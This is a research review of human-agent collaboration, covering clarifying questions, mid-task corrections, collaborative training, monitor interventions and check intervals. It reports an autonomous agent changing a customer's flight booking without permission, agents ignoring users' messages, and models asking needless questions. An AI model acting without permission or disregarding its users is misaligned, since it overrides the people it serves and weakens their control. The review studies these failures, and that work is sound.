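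A person can see the screen change, but a change reaches an agent only when software adds it to the model's input. Collaborative Gym therefore notifies the agent when the shared workspace or the agent's private search window changes, when a message arrives, and when nothing has happened for a while. In the more elaborate of two designs, the agent first chooses whether to work, write to the person or do nothing, and then decides on the details. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simulated user, this design finished 94.1 per cent of travel plans within 30 steps, compared with 67.7 per cent for the simpler design, which made both choices at once.

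Shao and colleagues also compared free interaction with strict alternation, using the same agent with professional travel planners and data analysts. In travel planning, people were more satisfied with free interaction (3.95 out of 5, against 3.55) and preferred it in 14 of 20 comparisons. Plan quality hardly differed, at 0.84 and 0.81 out of 1. Participants liked being able to step in while the agent kept working.

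Working at the same time may also have drawbacks. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded 50 professionals, including an architect and a music producer, as they used Claude and other agents on problems from their own jobs. Sessions with more parallel work tended to get lower ratings for collaboration. The correlation was weak (−0.24), and people may have been more likely to carry on by themselves when the agent was slow or unhelpful. The comparison by Shao and colleagues was small, but it is better evidence about the rule for taking turns because it changed nothing else.

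A person can use their turn to ask a question instead of giving an instruction. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses a case study in which a person guided coding agents that were trying to speed up kernels, the low-level programs that do a computer's heavy calculation. The person mostly asked questions that the agent could answer by measuring something, such as whether a claimed speed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. Such short questions let a person redirect the work without knowing the solution. However, the analysis started from the questions that came before the largest gains, so it doesn't show how often similar questions produced no gain.

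### How a message changes work in progress

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent whose plan is an ordinary to-do file. A planner model writes the file, and an executor model carries out the first unfinished item. The planner then reviews the result and updates the list. The user can pause the run at any time, which suspends all calls to the models. The user can then change the list, correct a program or run a command before letting the agent continue. If the user deletes an unfinished item, the executor never carries it out, and all the files produced so far stay in place.

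Yang and Weng tested the system on GAIA, the set of research questions also used for Magentic-UI, with nobody intervening in any of the runs. It answered 70.9 per cent of the validation questions correctly, compared with 67.4 per cent for OpenAI's DeepResearch, and 74.1 per cent of the test questions. These scores show that an agent with an editable plan can also do well alone, which is useful to know because a developer might fear that such an interface would get in the way. Yang and Weng conclude that "collaboration enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability", but to show that collaboration helped, they would have had to run the same agent on the same questions with and without a person.

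Only some of the messages a user sends during the work require a new plan. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent trained on many kinds of message, including corrections, new files, changed deadlines and unrelated questions. If a user asks about progress, the agent replies briefly while the work continues. If the user changes the goal, the agent starts a new task but keeps any earlier work that is still valid.

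*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle changes to a request partway through a task. The researchers took 165 web tasks and removed or altered part of each request, so that the agent could not reliably succeed without a later message. That message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, and it arrived after 60 per cent of the steps the agent had needed for the original request.

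When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 without a message. In the 21 tasks it completed either way, it used about two fewer actions with the message, so it was not starting over. In one task it succeeded only without the message.

The failures often occurred because the website still contained entries based on old assumptions. In one example, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had entered a starting point, the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message and still report times for the old route, because it had not changed the "From" field. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route.

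The messages helped so much partly because, by design, they contained information the agent needed. The study doesn't compare them with a complete request at the start, so it can't show how much is lost when information comes late. The agent could also repair any earlier work that the messages made invalid. It would be a much harder test if the user changed their mind after the agent had sent an email or paid for a flight.

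People can also change the work in ways the agent cannot detect. In one of the recordings by Hayati and colleagues, an architect liked the zoning in Claude's floor plan but rebuilt the walls in separate design software to fix the route through the lobby. An agent with access only to the chat would have no record of this change. Across all sessions, people used 65.9 per cent of the agents' outputs as they were, modified 19.1 per cent and rejected 15.0 per cent. These figures measure whether people accepted the outputs, not whether the outputs were correct.

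### Did working with a person improve the result?

Shao and colleagues compared collaborative and autonomous agents on three tasks: planning trips, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. They first used GPT-4o to simulate the person and gave it relevant information that the agent lacked. Each team had 30 steps. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the more elaborate collaborative design. The last row for each task multiplies the share of finished results by their average score, so an unfinished result counts as zero.

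| Task | Measure | Agent alone | Agent with simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Finished | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| | Average score of finished results (0–1) | 0.577 | 0.682 |
| | Score with unfinished results as zero | 0.571 | 0.642 |
| Related-work writing | Finished | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| | Average score of finished results (0–1) | 0.617 | 0.736 |
| | Score with unfinished results as zero | 0.598 | 0.662 |
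| Data analysis | Finished | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Average score of finished results (0–1) | 0.358 | 0.365 |
| | Score with unfinished results as zero | 0.358 | 0.345 |

The collaborative agent finished fewer tasks than the autonomous agent, but its finished work scored higher, by 0.105 points in travel planning and 0.119 in related-work writing. When unfinished tasks count as zero, both gains shrink to about 0.07. Scoring data analysis the same way turns a small gain into a small loss, and the autonomous agent scores higher with all four models tested. With GPT-4o, the autonomous agent also scores higher in travel planning. Collaboration therefore had a clear advantage only for some combinations of model and task.

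In the failures that Shao and colleagues examined, the most common problem was that the agent ignored the user's messages (46 per cent of cases). In 33 per cent it repeated or left out actions, and in 26 per cent it sent repetitive messages that took no account of earlier ones. All of these problems waste steps, and the team delivers nothing if it runs out of steps.

The researchers then recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need, who completed 150 runs with an agent based on GPT-4o. Users compared the results with what the autonomous agent produced from the initial request alone.

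| Result with real people | Travel planning | Related-work writing | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the autonomous agent's result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |

Every team finished its task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people making sure that the work got done. It may also have helped that the teams could take more actions. They averaged about 42 per run, while the simulation allowed 30 steps.

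Satisfaction was lowest for related-work writing, where users knew the field and had firm views on how to organise the papers. They often had to direct the agent step by step. They also made more changes themselves, taking 32 per cent of their actions directly in the workspace, compared with 21 per cent in data analysis. Users who know exactly what they want have the most to contribute, but may find it tiring to explain it one message at a time.

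Even with real people, 65 per cent of runs had communication failures, and in 40 per cent the agent lost track of the state of the task or the collaboration. One agent kept hitting the same programming error without asking for help or using the person's suggestions. These were 2024 models, and current ones probably lose track less often.

### Does the older warning about joint planning still apply?

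*Collaborative Gym* compares a person and an agent working together with the agent alone, but not with the person alone. The 1999 experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* included that comparison. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task under different divisions of labour with an automated system, and the results were worst when the person and the system generated options together.

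This result may not carry over to most work with language models. A dynamic control task keeps changing, so the operator has no time to compare two sets of options, while someone planning a trip usually does. The quality of a trip plan also depends largely on the traveller's tastes, whereas good performance in a control task doesn't depend on the operator's. The warning seems most relevant when the agent already has all the necessary information and a delay would do harm, because the person then adds coordination work but little knowledge.

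Another finding from the experiment is more likely to apply. People performed best when the system carried out the chosen option for them, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, those who had not helped carry out the option recovered less well. This could happen with any kind of automation, because someone who has not followed the work has to find out what state it is in before they can repair it. A developer who returns to a broken program after an agent has made fifty changes faces much the same problem.

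Taking turns might therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve the usual result, since it keeps the person familiar enough with the work to take over. The experience of real users in *Collaborative Gym* fits this idea, as they finished every run despite frequent communication failures. But they all took part from the start, so the study can't compare them with people who joined late. Nobody has yet shown how much a person needs to participate to be able to take over.

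### When is a question worth asking?

A question takes little effort for an agent, but it may interrupt someone who is doing something else. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess would cost L minutes of extra work, and answering takes the person c minutes, including the time needed to remember what the job was about. If the answer would settle the matter, the question saves time on average when

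p × L > c

When there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has the wrong city in mind, and the mistake would waste an hour, it should ask which city the user means if the user can answer in less than six minutes. If the request already makes the city clear, there is no chance of a mistake and asking wastes time. Unnecessary questions also reduce the time that coding agents save by working alone.

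Some models ask questions even when the answer is obvious. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) showed models a list of three items and a short instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and the models had to either act or ask one question. Four of the five models in the main study asked on roughly 82 to 93 per cent of requests that had only one possible meaning. The fifth, Phi-4, asked on about 36 per cent.

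These rates don't describe language models in general. To study unnecessary questions, the researchers chose models that asked them often but not always, and only five of 13 model families qualified. All five models were small, and the task was deliberately artificial. Still, the study shows that the problem can be hard to fix with an instruction. When the researchers told one model not to ask unnecessary questions, a simulated supervisor had to intervene more often in all three repetitions. In one of them, it intervened 80 times in 200 tasks instead of 67.

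Larger models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions on a benchmark of workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its tasks, 3 per cent against 11. But the models differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't show whether Claude's questions were better.

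An agent can estimate p by working out the consequences of each possible answer. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that writes programs for the alternative answers and checks whether the programs behave differently. If they all behave the same, the answer doesn't matter and the agent has no reason to ask. With a limit of five questions, this method identified the necessary questions better than three other methods for all four models tested.

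Agents can also reduce c by grouping their questions. According to *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-5-Coder tended to ask for all the missing information in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about a data type, wait for the answer and only then ask about the sort order, so the person has to return to the job for each question.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) compares asking all questions before coding with continuing to ask while coding. For both models tested, asking everything first led to better software and a more accurate understanding of the client's requirements. The agents that kept asking may have struggled to work new answers into code they had already written. This result is evidence against interleaving for its own sake, but it applies best when the client knows the requirements from the start. Early questions can't uncover a preference the client forms only after seeing a first version.

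Another approach is to predict when a person will want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a web agent that prompts its user only at the moments it predicts. In a preliminary study, users rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than a version without the prediction, but they had used that version first, and the increase may be partly due to their growing used to the task. Predicting people's reactions remains difficult. Hayati and colleagues asked models to forecast whether a professional would adopt, modify or reject an agent's output. GPT-6 scored 51.3 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

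### Training models to collaborate

Training is one reason models guess instead of asking. Developers often reward a model for the quality of its next reply, and a complete answer usually looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation.

For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for reply m is the average score of the conversations that follow from it:

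reward(m) = average of [task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interaction score]

The task score measures whether the user reached their goal, such as a program that passes its tests. Length is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the conversation. λ sets the penalty for longer conversations, which make the user read and write more. A language model gives the interaction score. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

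In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model wrote the function at once, but also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of single replies rated the full program higher, but the question earned a higher reward over the next two or three turns because it led to the right program.

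Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. Compared with prompting the same model to ask questions, one trained version raised the share of problems solved with a simulated user from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent in coding and from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent in maths. So the average relative gain of 18.5 per cent they report for their best versions amounts to only a few percentage points.

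They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the ordinary model and took 10.4 per cent less time. They took 15.6 per cent less time than users of the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions.

The trained model did not fully avoid such questions either. Wu and colleagues tested it on a set of ambiguous and clear questions that it had not seen in training:

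| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Training more than tripled the rate of useful questions but also nearly tripled the rate of needless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often people's requests are ambiguous and how much trouble a wrong guess causes them.

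Later work explicitly accounts for the effort users spend answering questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), an agent receives a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer, but loses 0.1 for each question that takes moderate effort and 0.5 for each that takes a lot. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents with simulated users in eight environments, and reports that the benefits carried over to real users in some evaluations.

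All these methods depend on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another had learned from users' messages in real conversations with chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won only 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1 per cent.

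Suh and colleagues suggest that models role-playing as users are too cooperative and predictable. Real users leave things out, get frustrated and phrase things confusingly, so an assistant trained only with cooperative users is unprepared for them. Using a larger simulator helped significantly when it was trained on human messages, but not when it was a role-playing model.

*CollabLLM*'s success is somewhat surprising given this result, since it also used a role-playing simulator. But Wu and colleagues used a different reward and a larger assistant, so the later study doesn't overturn their findings. It does show that progress with simulated users may be a poor guide to progress with real ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) takes the more promising approach of learning the simulator from human conversations before using it to train an agent. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, the realistic simulator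 helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference to maths or coding. So collaborative training may teach a model to find out what people want without making it better at solving problems.

### Should collaboration come before autonomy?

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should develop systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy. They give three main reasons. Models confidently state falsehoods, which a person can correct. Requests are often ambiguous, and a person can clarify them. When an autonomous agent causes harm, it may be unclear who is responsible, whereas a human supervisor can answer for the decision.

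Critics can reply that people give inconsistent or mistaken feedback, slow the system down and cost money. Zou and colleagues accept that these are real costs, and weigh them with a simple formula for the value of a system:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

The best amount of human involvement is the amount that maximizes U, which depends on the value of a successful task (V), the success rate (S), the cost of human involvement (C_h) and the cost of errors (C_e). The paper concedes that this amount will fall as models improve, which gives its critics a strong argument.

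Suppose a task is worth €100 and each failure costs a further €20. If an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with a person's help, the help is worth up to €24, with €20 from extra successes and €4 from avoided damage. If a better agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time alone and 97 per cent with help, the help is worth only €2.40, less than a few minutes of a professional's time would cost. The rise in the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without intervention may be a sign of this shift.

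The argument for collaboration is then strongest where failures are expensive. If a failure in the second case cost €5,000 instead of €20, the same two-point improvement would be worth €102. The argument also remains strong where success depends on wishes the person has not expressed. Neither point requires developers to build collaborative systems first, because the same system can support both ways of working, as *ResearStudio* does.

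More recently, *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tasks with different levels of human authority, in six areas that included customer service, research and coding. Making the human and the model equal partners rescued up to 65.4 per cent of the tasks that failed without a human, and raised task scores by up to 36.7 points. These are the best results across five models, so the typical benefit was smaller. Giving the human more authority than an equal partner brought smaller additional gains and sometimes made results worse.

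In one task, a customer wanted to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights the following day. The autonomous agent changed the booking without permission and left it in business class. When the agent worked as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, confirmed the flights and got approval before making the change. When the human was in charge, the booking was also correct, but the conversation took 50 per cent more turns.

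## At which point does an intervention change the outcome?

An intervention can save a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Most experiments on this use a second model to monitor the agent. They show that the monitor can predict failure accurately and still make the results much worse, partly because some runs that are likely to fail can't be saved. The best moment to intervene depends on what is wrong. Information about the goal loses most of its value within the first third of a run, while some mistakes are easiest to fix at the last step.

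### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose that an agent attempts the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a monitor that may interrupt it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the monitor's effect with three rates:

- The failure rate p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone.
- The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with the monitor.
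- The disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that become failures with the monitor.

The monitor saves a share r of the failures and spoils a share d of the successes, so the success rate changes by

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if this is above zero. That requires p × r > d − p × d, or p × (r + d) > d, which gives

p > d / (r + d)

If the monitor is as likely to turn a success into a failure as to do the reverse, intervening is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than half the time.

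Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent, running on the small model Qwen-3-8B, failed 89 per cent of the time. The recovery rate was 12 per cent and the disruption rate 56 per cent, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82 per cent. Out of 1,000 such tasks, the monitor would save about 107 of the 890 that the agent would otherwise fail and spoil about 62 of the 110 that the agent would otherwise complete. The net gain is about 45 tasks, or 4.5 percentage points.

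The formula is true by definition for the runs that supplied the three rates, so the pilot could not test it. A better test is whether the rates carry over to new tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94 per cent of the time, and the pilot's rates would have predicted a gain of about 8 points. The best version of the monitor gained 2.8 points. The pilot's rates predicted the direction correctly, but the recovery rate must have been lower on the full set.

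The monitor, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it would rate the step from the failed run as riskier about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows the best of these four versions for each agent.

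| Agent's model | HotPotQA, alone → with critic | GAIA, alone → with critic | ALFWorld, alone → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

No version of the intervention beat the agent alone on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, or on GAIA. Even with the best version, MiniMax lost 25.5 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA.

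Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded at once. The agent often then abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which led the critic to keep interrupting until it had used its three interventions. With Qwen on HotPotQA, a simple rule against interrupting during the first five steps gave a success rate of 53 per cent, close to the 54 per cent the critic reached at its best setting. The agent alone reached 57 per cent.

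### Warnings and new information

In these experiments, a model intervened by warning the agent only that the agent was likely to fail. A person may know a fact or a preference that the agent can't find out, which should raise the recovery rate. Someone who knows the subject may also recognise that an odd first step is sensible and leave it alone, which should lower the disruption rate. But people may also misread the work or give bad advice. The experiments did not measure either rate for people, so a person can't use the 82 per cent threshold to decide when to step in.

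A longer message isn't enough to solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues also had the agent's own model explain what might be wrong whenever the critic raised an alarm. On HotPotQA, this raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, still below its rate without intervention, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent. Because the same model was doing the task, its explanation could add little information that the agent didn't already have.

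The result was very different in the web tasks of Zou, Miao and colleagues, where a message supplied a missing requirement partway through. For Claude Opus 4.5, the message turned 70 of 143 failures into successes and one of 22 successes into a failure. The recovery rate was therefore 49 per cent and the disruption rate about 5 per cent, which puts the threshold at about 8.5 per cent. This is a favourable case, but it shows that a mid-run interruption need not disrupt the agent if it contains something the agent needs.

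### Risk of failure and value of help

Suppose one agent has searched the wrong rooms but has plenty of time left, while another has made an irreversible mistake. Both may be equally likely to fail if they continue. A stronger model could rescue the first run but would only add to the cost of the second.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen state and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They scored each outcome, adding points for success and deducting them for failure, for the steps taken and for handing over. Quitting scored zero. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and quitting was best in 48 per cent. A monitor that uses only the risk score can't distinguish between these cases.

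Zhang and colleagues then trained monitors on the same 26 features of a run, with the same learning method and the same way of setting thresholds. A monitor trained to predict whether the agent would fail if it continued had an average regret of 0.51, while one trained to predict the score after a handover had an average regret of 0.09. Correcting the probabilities given by a measure of the agent's confidence cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged, because it didn't change which states scored higher than others.

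The expert in those tests was idealised, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks in which the agent could hand over to GPT-5.4. With a monitor that predicted failure, the agent handed over 48 per cent of the tasks and succeeded at 37 per cent. With a monitor trained on the results of intervening, it handed over 35 per cent and succeeded at 45 per cent. Handing over every task gave a 40 per cent success rate. However, the scoring subtracted as much for a failure as it added for a success, and the second monitor scored only 0.030 more than quitting every task at the start. The researchers also can't say how much of that monitor's advantage over the first came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit.

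The benefit was much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotPotQA, a difference that could be due to chance. Good timing has little value if the help is poor, and the help here was weak because the same model checked its work and answered again. When the researchers replaced this check with the correct answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, while the gain on HotPotQA hardly changed.

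The same reasoning applies when the intervention is a fresh start. Suppose that an agent succeeds half the time and that a monitor correctly classifies 90 per cent of its successes and 90 per cent of its failures. If a restarted task succeeds with probability R, acting on the alarms changes the success rate by

0.5 × 0.9 × R − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − R) = 0.5R − 0.05

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, report that a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90 per cent loses 5 points if restarts never work and gains 35 if they work 80 per cent of the time. They also analysed restarts in real coding runs on 19 faults in a mathematics library. Restarting seemed to gain 2.29 points with one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. With a second model, restarting lost 42.29 points.

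False alarms can cancel the benefit of intervening even when failures are easy to detect. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 87.9 per cent of a robot controller's failures. Stopping and resetting the robot after each alarm would have helped only if fewer than 1.01 per cent of the successful runs had set off an alarm, and the actual rate was 7.25 per cent. Only about 14 per cent of the runs were heading for failure, and the average correct alarm came at step 133 of 220, when most of the time had been used.

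### What would have saved a failed run?

Comparing whole runs can't show whether a particular action was the mistake. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions happen by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses both problems by replaying failed runs with a single action changed. The agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. Another model reads the whole failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action. The agent then continues alone.

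Each replay has a control, in which the worker's original action runs again from the same point. After five attempts of each kind, the score is

repair = share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action

The control matters because restarting the worker alone can change the result. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without changing anything else, the worker succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

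The study tested 13 models on 62 failures that the worker repeated. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, and the lowest score was 32.3, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No model succeeded on five of the failures, perhaps because the worker had made several independent mistakes.

In one run, a customer was due compensation for late deliveries, and the worker sent an incomplete email at step 43. When seven of the models replaced that email, all five attempts succeeded for each model, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount one step earlier, at step 42, and none of its five attempts succeeded, compared with three of the five controls.

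The table combines the models' choices according to where in the run they intervened.

| Position of the changed action | Choices | Success with original action | Success with new action | Repair, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 62 | 19% | 66% | 47.1 |
| Second quarter | 50 | 5% | 40% | 35.6 |
| Third quarter | 206 | 2% | 29% | 26.8 |
| Last quarter, before the final step | 357 | 9% | 48% | 38.5 |
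| Final step | 117 | 0% | 90% | 90.4 |

The models chose the final step mainly when the only fault was a missing last action, which is easy to add, so these figures don't mean that people should wait until the end. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the final step every time, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Often more than one moment is suitable. If a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a supervisor can make it read the policy at step 5 or correct the payment at step 40. After the early correction, the worker still has to apply the policy properly, while the later one fixes the amount directly.

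In a second test, five models supervised runs without knowing how they would end. Each model saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened and could replace one action per run. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 runs that were heading for success. The resulting gain in success on the failing runs still varied by model, from 30.6 to 45.5 points.

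GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest effect, although it was among the better models at explaining failures afterwards. On the same failing runs, it scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor. In 81 per cent of its interventions it made the worker read something, such as an order or a policy, while the other supervisors did this less than half the time. It also tended to step in earliest, and the worker could repeat the same mistake later.

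False alarms did almost no harm in this test, unlike the critic's interruptions. The supervisors usually replaced a refund or email with one of their own, and the worker then finished the job. The researchers had also chosen successful runs that the worker could complete at least 80 per cent of the time when restarted, so these runs were hard to spoil. The workers were small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the effects may differ in size with stronger agents.

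### People step in later than models

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had people and models monitor the same small language model as it worked on brain teasers. Its reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time, and the monitor could interrupt once with a message. People interrupted in 74 per cent of cases and models in 94 per cent. On average, people interrupted 74 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and models 24 per cent of the way through.

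People were also less likely than models to interrupt when the solver would have succeeded alone. On the six puzzles where this was the case, people interrupted 37 per cent of the time and models 72 per cent. When models could read all the reasoning and knew whether the answer was correct, they never interrupted on these puzzles. People in the equivalent condition still interrupted 40 per cent of the time, sometimes to praise the solver or to point out a flawed step on the way to a correct answer.

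The models' early messages often helped, although by the rule above waiting should reduce disruptions because it gives a monitor more evidence. Across mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, their interventions changed 25.5 per cent of answers from wrong to right and only 5.4 per cent from right to wrong. Many of the messages contained most of the solution rather than just a warning. Early interruption therefore looks less harmful in itself than the HotPotQA results might suggest.

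The comparison with people is small, with 25 participants in the main condition and 30 puzzles. The participants were judging someone else's puzzle, so they had no wishes of their own and no expensive work at stake. Someone whose agent is preparing the wrong report might object much sooner. But if people tend to wait, they are better able to catch mistakes in the work than a misunderstanding that shaped it from the start.

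### How often should a person check?

Someone supervising a long job can't watch every step, so they need to decide how often to check. Engineers faced a similar question with early computers, which could lose hours of work when a program failed. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young calculated how often a computer should save its progress. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the result ever since.

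The following calculation applies Young's formula to a person checking an agent. It is idealised, and it shows how the quantities trade off rather than giving a schedule to follow. Suppose that each check takes c minutes, that errors arise at a rate of λ per minute, and that the person checks every T minutes. Checking costs c/T for each minute of the agent's work. An error arises on average halfway between two checks, so the agent wastes T/2 minutes before the person finds it. The total cost per minute is

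cost = c/T + λ × T/2

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second one large. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −c/T² + λ/2 = 0. This gives

T = √(2c/λ)

If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent makes one error every 10 hours, then λ is 1/600 per minute and T is √6,000, or about 77 minutes. Checks and wasted work together take about 13 minutes for every 100 minutes of the agent's work. The exact interval matters little, since checking every 45 minutes or every 130 would take about 15.

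People also miss errors. If each check catches an error only half the time, the error survives one further interval on average, so the agent wastes 1.5T minutes instead of 0.5T. The best interval becomes

T = √(c/(1.5λ))

With the same figures, this is √2,000, or about 45 minutes, and the time lost rises to about 22 minutes in every 100. A less reliable checker should therefore check more often, as long as the misses are independent. If the person would overlook the same error every time, extra checks waste time.

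The calculation rests on several other assumptions:

- Errors arise at a constant rate, although the evidence on long runs suggests that one error can make others more likely.
- All work after an error is useless, and the person can find the error and keep everything before it. If they have to return to the last check instead, the first formula becomes √(c/λ), which gives about 55 minutes.
- A check never spoils good work, and every error is reversible.
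- A minute of the person's time is worth the same as a minute of the agent's. If the agent's time is worth a tenth as much, the first interval grows from 77 minutes to about four hours.

Young assumed that a computer failure is obvious at once and that the machine returns to its last saved state, so it loses half an interval of work on average. A person, however, may learn of an agent's error only at the next check. The formula gives the same answer in both cases only because we assume the person keeps the work done before the error.

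Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a more detailed model in which each step has its own error rate and time requirements. The model works backwards from the end of the job to schedule the checks that minimise the expected time. They tested these schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents filling a shopping basket, editing images and playing a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

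The time saved depended on where the error was. The scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29 per cent for early errors, because the agent had less work to redo, and by about 2 per cent for errors in the middle. For late errors, they increased it by 4.5 per cent. Every timed comparison contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller for an agent that usually gets the whole task right.

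### Four moments to intervene

Before the plan, at plan approval, before an irreversible action and after the result, a person sees different things and can change different things.

| Moment | What the person can see | What they can still change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | The request | The goal and all the work | They must guess what the agent will misunderstand |
| At plan approval | The intended steps | The goal and all the work | Some faults appear only during execution |
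| Before an irreversible action | The work so far and the exact action | That action and everything after it | Earlier work may already rest on a mistake |
| After the result | The finished work | Anything reversible | The agent has already spent the time |

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the best evidence on how much waiting harms the outcome. The researchers removed information from 84 tasks and restored it at fixed points in the run. In one example, an agent spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tool-use tasks. "Goal" means the request left out what the agent should produce, and "input" means it left out which data to use.

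| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal after 10 per cent of the run can recover almost completely, but one that learns it after 70 per cent does no better than one that never learns it. Input information loses its value more gradually, perhaps because the agent can find some of it by exploring. Each group has only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Late information can still help. On a set of coding tasks, telling the agent about a missing rule after 90 per cent of the run raised success from 56 to 68 per cent.

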